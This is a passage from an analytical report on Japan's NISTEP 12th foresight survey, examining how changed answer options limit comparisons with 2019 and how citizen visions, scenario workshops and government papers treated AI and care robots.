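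Acceptance is distinct from ethics, since residents might be fond of a robot whose maker sells the recordings, or reject one that raises no ethical problem. Acceptance also differs from culture and values, mostly because it is easier to change. A few months of trials might reassure residents who find the robot frightening, but would hardly change what families believe they owe their parents.

The government could repeal the staffing rule, or let a few homes try the robot with fewer carers. A regulatory sandbox allows such a trial for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules suspended. A special zone relaxes rules within a particular area.

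The new options are clearer than the old one, but two of them can still cover opposite opinions. An expert who wants to abolish the staffing rule and an expert who wants a strict new safety law for robots would both tick "law and regulation". Similarly, "social acceptance" could mean persuading residents to take the robot, or asking them whether they want it and respecting a refusal. Respondents could explain their choices only in an optional comment of up to 250 characters.

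Some of the old overlap also remains, now between the options on standards and law. The standards option includes building or changing domestic "rules and systems", so an expert worried about the staffing rule could reasonably choose it instead of the law option.

The list for technological realisation is shorter, with nine named options. It includes ethics, acceptance and law, but omits culture and values as well as zones and sandboxes. Its acceptance option also includes "co-creation", in which researchers develop something together with the people it affects. On the list for social realisation, co-creation is part of the cooperation option. The acceptance shares from the two lists therefore measure slightly different things, even for the same topic.

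### Why the shares cannot be compared with 2019

In 2019, respondents could tick any number of measures. On the topic about a social consensus between humans and machines, they ticked an average of 3.6 each, not counting "other", and 69% ticked ELSI. In 2024, respondents could tick at most three. If all those 2019 respondents had ticked exactly three, and every measure had lost ticks in the same proportion, the share ticking ELSI would have fallen to about 58% even if no one's opinion had changed.

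In practice a limit lowers the shares by more than that, because people who would have ticked only one or two boxes do not tick more to make up for those who have to tick fewer. Suppose half the respondents would tick two boxes and half would tick five, an average of 3.5. With a limit of three, the average falls to 2.5, and the shares fall by more than a quarter.

The limit also affects some topics more than others. In 2019, respondents ticked an average of 4.2 measures for robots that support older people, but only 2.8 for dialogue systems. A limit of three would remove at least 29% of the ticks for the robots and might remove far fewer for dialogue systems. The gap between robots and software on law and ethics was one of the clearest patterns in 2019, and it would probably narrow even if experts' views had not changed.

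Adding the new shares together does not recreate the old ELSI figure either, because respondents could choose more than one option. For example, if 30% chose acceptance, 20% ethics and 15% culture and values, the share who chose at least one could be anything from 30%, if everyone who chose ethics or culture and values also chose acceptance, to 65%, if nobody chose more than one. NISTEP could calculate the exact share from the individual answers, but the published percentages are not enough. Even that share would not fully match the old figure, since the old option also covered legal issues and 小林's examples of it do not mention lifestyles.

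The 2024 list of options is also longer, which affects comparisons with 2019. Someone choosing three of the thirteen options (including "other") at random would pick any given one 23% of the time. A 30% share for ethics would therefore be fairly high in 2024, though it would have been unremarkable for many topics in 2019.

In 2024, NISTEP required respondents to answer the questions on expertise, importance, Japan's international advantage and dates, but let them skip the ones on what Japan should deal with first. The percentage choosing social acceptance therefore depends on whether it is calculated from everyone who rated the topic or only from those who answered the question.

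Comparisons between topics within the 12th survey are much safer, because everyone chose from the same list with the same limit. If far more experts chose acceptance for a care robot than for a translation program, the difference would be meaningful, but it would show only their priorities, because an expert who thought a robot needed money, trained staff, a new law and public acceptance had to leave one out.

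### What NISTEP has reported about AI topics

The summaries of the 12th survey do not state what share of experts chose acceptance, ethics, values or law for any AI topic, either in the field of "AI, ICT, analytics and services" or in the new field of cross-cutting social issues. The shares are missing both from *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, which reports that more than 4,700 experts took part, and from the papers in which NISTEP staff have presented results on AI. The summaries give importance scores and some expected dates, but not the number of respondents per topic. Without the shares, they cannot show whether experts now put public acceptance ahead of legislation for robots, or whether generative AI made them more concerned about the ethics of software.

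They show that social conditions have become topics in their own right. NISTEP's invitation to respondents explains that the new field includes the humanities and social sciences. Its committee, chaired by 小林傳司 (Tadashi Kobayashi), an emeritus professor at Osaka University, also considered which viewpoints and values to ask the seven technical committees to include in their work. Social concerns could therefore enter the wording of an AI topic before experts answered questions about it. Wording probably affected the answers on law and ethics in 2019.

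The 44 AI topics that 岸本 and 富澤 found in the 12th survey include social consensus between humans and machines, preventing the spread of disinformation, ethics review in medicine, and a working environment open to everyone, including people with severe disabilities. For the consensus topic, the answer "social acceptance" overlaps with the goal, as ELSI did in 2019.

NISTEP's respondents expected that by 2038 wide use of AI and robots would create new jobs, make ways of working more varied and halve average working hours in Japan. They expected a new kind of social security, such as a universal basic income, in 2041. If both dates are right, machines would take over much of people's work about three years before Japan had a new system for sharing out income, though three years is a small gap for forecasts this far ahead. Different people may also have answered the two topics, and shorter hours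 need not mean lower pay. The dates are at most a reason to look at what experts chose as priorities for each topic.

### What citizens imagined

NISTEP questioned citizens between 11 November 2022 and 24 January 2023, about a year and a half before it questioned the experts. Anyone could fill in the online questionnaire, which NISTEP adapted from a European Union survey and advertised through a press release, social media and its contacts. Respondents described a scene from everyday life in the future and could add what work they would do, whom they would live with and what new technologies they would have.

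NISTEP received 160 valid answers. About 60% of respondents were women, more than half were students or part-time workers, and 65 were in their twenties. Most were interested in science and technology. NISTEP warns that the sample does not represent the population, so the results do not apply to citizens in general.

Most of the scenes featured a lot of technology. In 117 of them, people relied on science and digital systems for convenience, efficiency or safety, and the characteristic words included robots, AI and self-driving cars. Only four respondents imagined people living without such systems or turning against them, and nine imagined both. All four said they often thought about the progress of technology.

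NISTEP counted a scene as technological whether or not the writer liked it, so the count of 117 out of 160 does not show public acceptance of AI. One man in his early forties imagined technology meant to train people's thinking, and a frightening gap between those who think and those who don't. Other respondents foresaw a digital divide, or a split between people who want to drive and people who leave it to the car. Nearly half said the future they had imagined would be better than the present, about a quarter did not know, and fewer than a fifth said it would be worse. About half associated their scene with happiness, and about half with worry.

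OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the questionnaire opened, so few respondents can have had much experience of generative AI. Respondents' ages are a bigger problem for judging care robots. The new technologies listed include a humanoid care robot, but only 13 respondents were in their sixties and none gave an age of seventy or over, so the sample lacks the people most likely to be cared for by one.

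NISTEP combined the answers with two workshops, research on 20 people it considered pioneers of future society, and interviews with eight such people. It drew six visions of a desirable society from these roughly 260 voices. In one, technology stays close to people, makes them happy and gives them room to breathe. In another, society revises its institutions and customs as times change.

The second of these visions fits the experts' option on law quite well, since both concern rules that can change quickly. Otherwise the two exercises overlap little. NISTEP did not ask citizens which uses of AI they would refuse or on what terms they would agree to them, and the experts had no option for limiting a technology that people did not want, unless they took "acceptance" or "law" to include this. They could answer that a topic would never be realised, but that is a forecast and need not reflect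 what they want to happen.

### Scenarios for living with AI

NISTEP came closer to bringing citizens and experts together when it built scenarios from the visions. Over 14 workshops, 46 researchers, business people and officials, most of them recruited through an open call, worked in four groups, each with its own theme. Each group wrote three scenarios set around 2045 to 2055, one of growth, one of collapse and one of transformation. Eight specialists commented on the drafts. Then 40 citizens, from teenagers to people over seventy, responded online, and the groups revised their work.

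The citizens responded to illustrated drafts of the transformation scenarios, which were meant to be hopeful. They could improve a future that the workshop groups had already chosen as the good one, but the exercise did not test whether they preferred it to the others. The groups also drew on Delphi topics, so agreement between the scenarios and the experts' questionnaire is not independent evidence.

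Scenarios ended well or badly depending on whether people could stay united while pursuing their own happiness, and whether they could live with AI and robots without losing their creativity and autonomy. In one collapse scenario, people came to depend on AI and stopped being creative, while in the matching transformation scenario they used AI as a conversation partner. Another group's scenarios depended on whether sharing work with machines would give people more time and calm.

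The transformation scenarios propose that robots do 70% of the work and humans 30%. People would deliberately leave some work unautomated to keep room for original ideas, and human work would centre on caring for others. Unlike the conditions in the experts' questionnaire, which concern what Japan must do to bring a technology into use, this division concerns how far people should use the technology once they can. For example, a care home could comply with the law and have all its residents' acceptance but still automate more than the scenarios recommend.

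Drawing on the scenarios, NISTEP argues that Japan needs more work on ELSI and on responsible research and innovation, because AI and robots affect people's inner lives as well as their jobs. In responsible research and innovation, researchers consider the effects of their work, and involve the people affected, from an early stage. NISTEP also expects acceptance of technology to differ greatly between generations, and wants a formal way for young people to help shape visions of the future, since they will live in it. That argument is fair for a thirty-year horizon, but for robots that care for today's older people, the views of older people matter more.

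### How government has used the 12th survey

Policymakers were involved in the survey from the start. The committee overseeing the expert questionnaire was chaired by 梶原ゆみ子 (Yumiko Kajiwara), a member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body at the centre of Japan's science policy. NISTEP also held the scenario workshops jointly with a Cabinet Office series on "comprehensive knowledge", the policy of bringing the humanities and social sciences into research.

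The survey then appeared in background papers for the Seventh Basic Plan, which covers 2026–2030. In one annex, the Cabinet Office collected visions of Japan's future from NISTEP, the Science Council of Japan, the business federation Keidanren and other bodies. The NISTEP entry lists the six visions and describes them as looking towards 2040, although the survey extends to 2055. It does not mention experts' answers on acceptance, ethics or law, even though officials consulted the source in June 2025, the month after NISTEP published its report on the questionnaire.

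The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used a different part of NISTEP's work. Its reference slides from 2026 reproduce four pages of NISTEP's explanatory material for the overall report, under the heading "outlook for the progress of technology". A fifth page, on the good and bad effects of science and technology on people and society, comes from the Cabinet Office.

Both documents are background material, so they show that officials consulted the survey but not that it changed a decision. The Cabinet Office took the citizens' visions from it, and the communications ministry took an outlook for technology. Neither use depended on the new answer options, the part of the survey designed to record obstacles to using AI systems in Japan.
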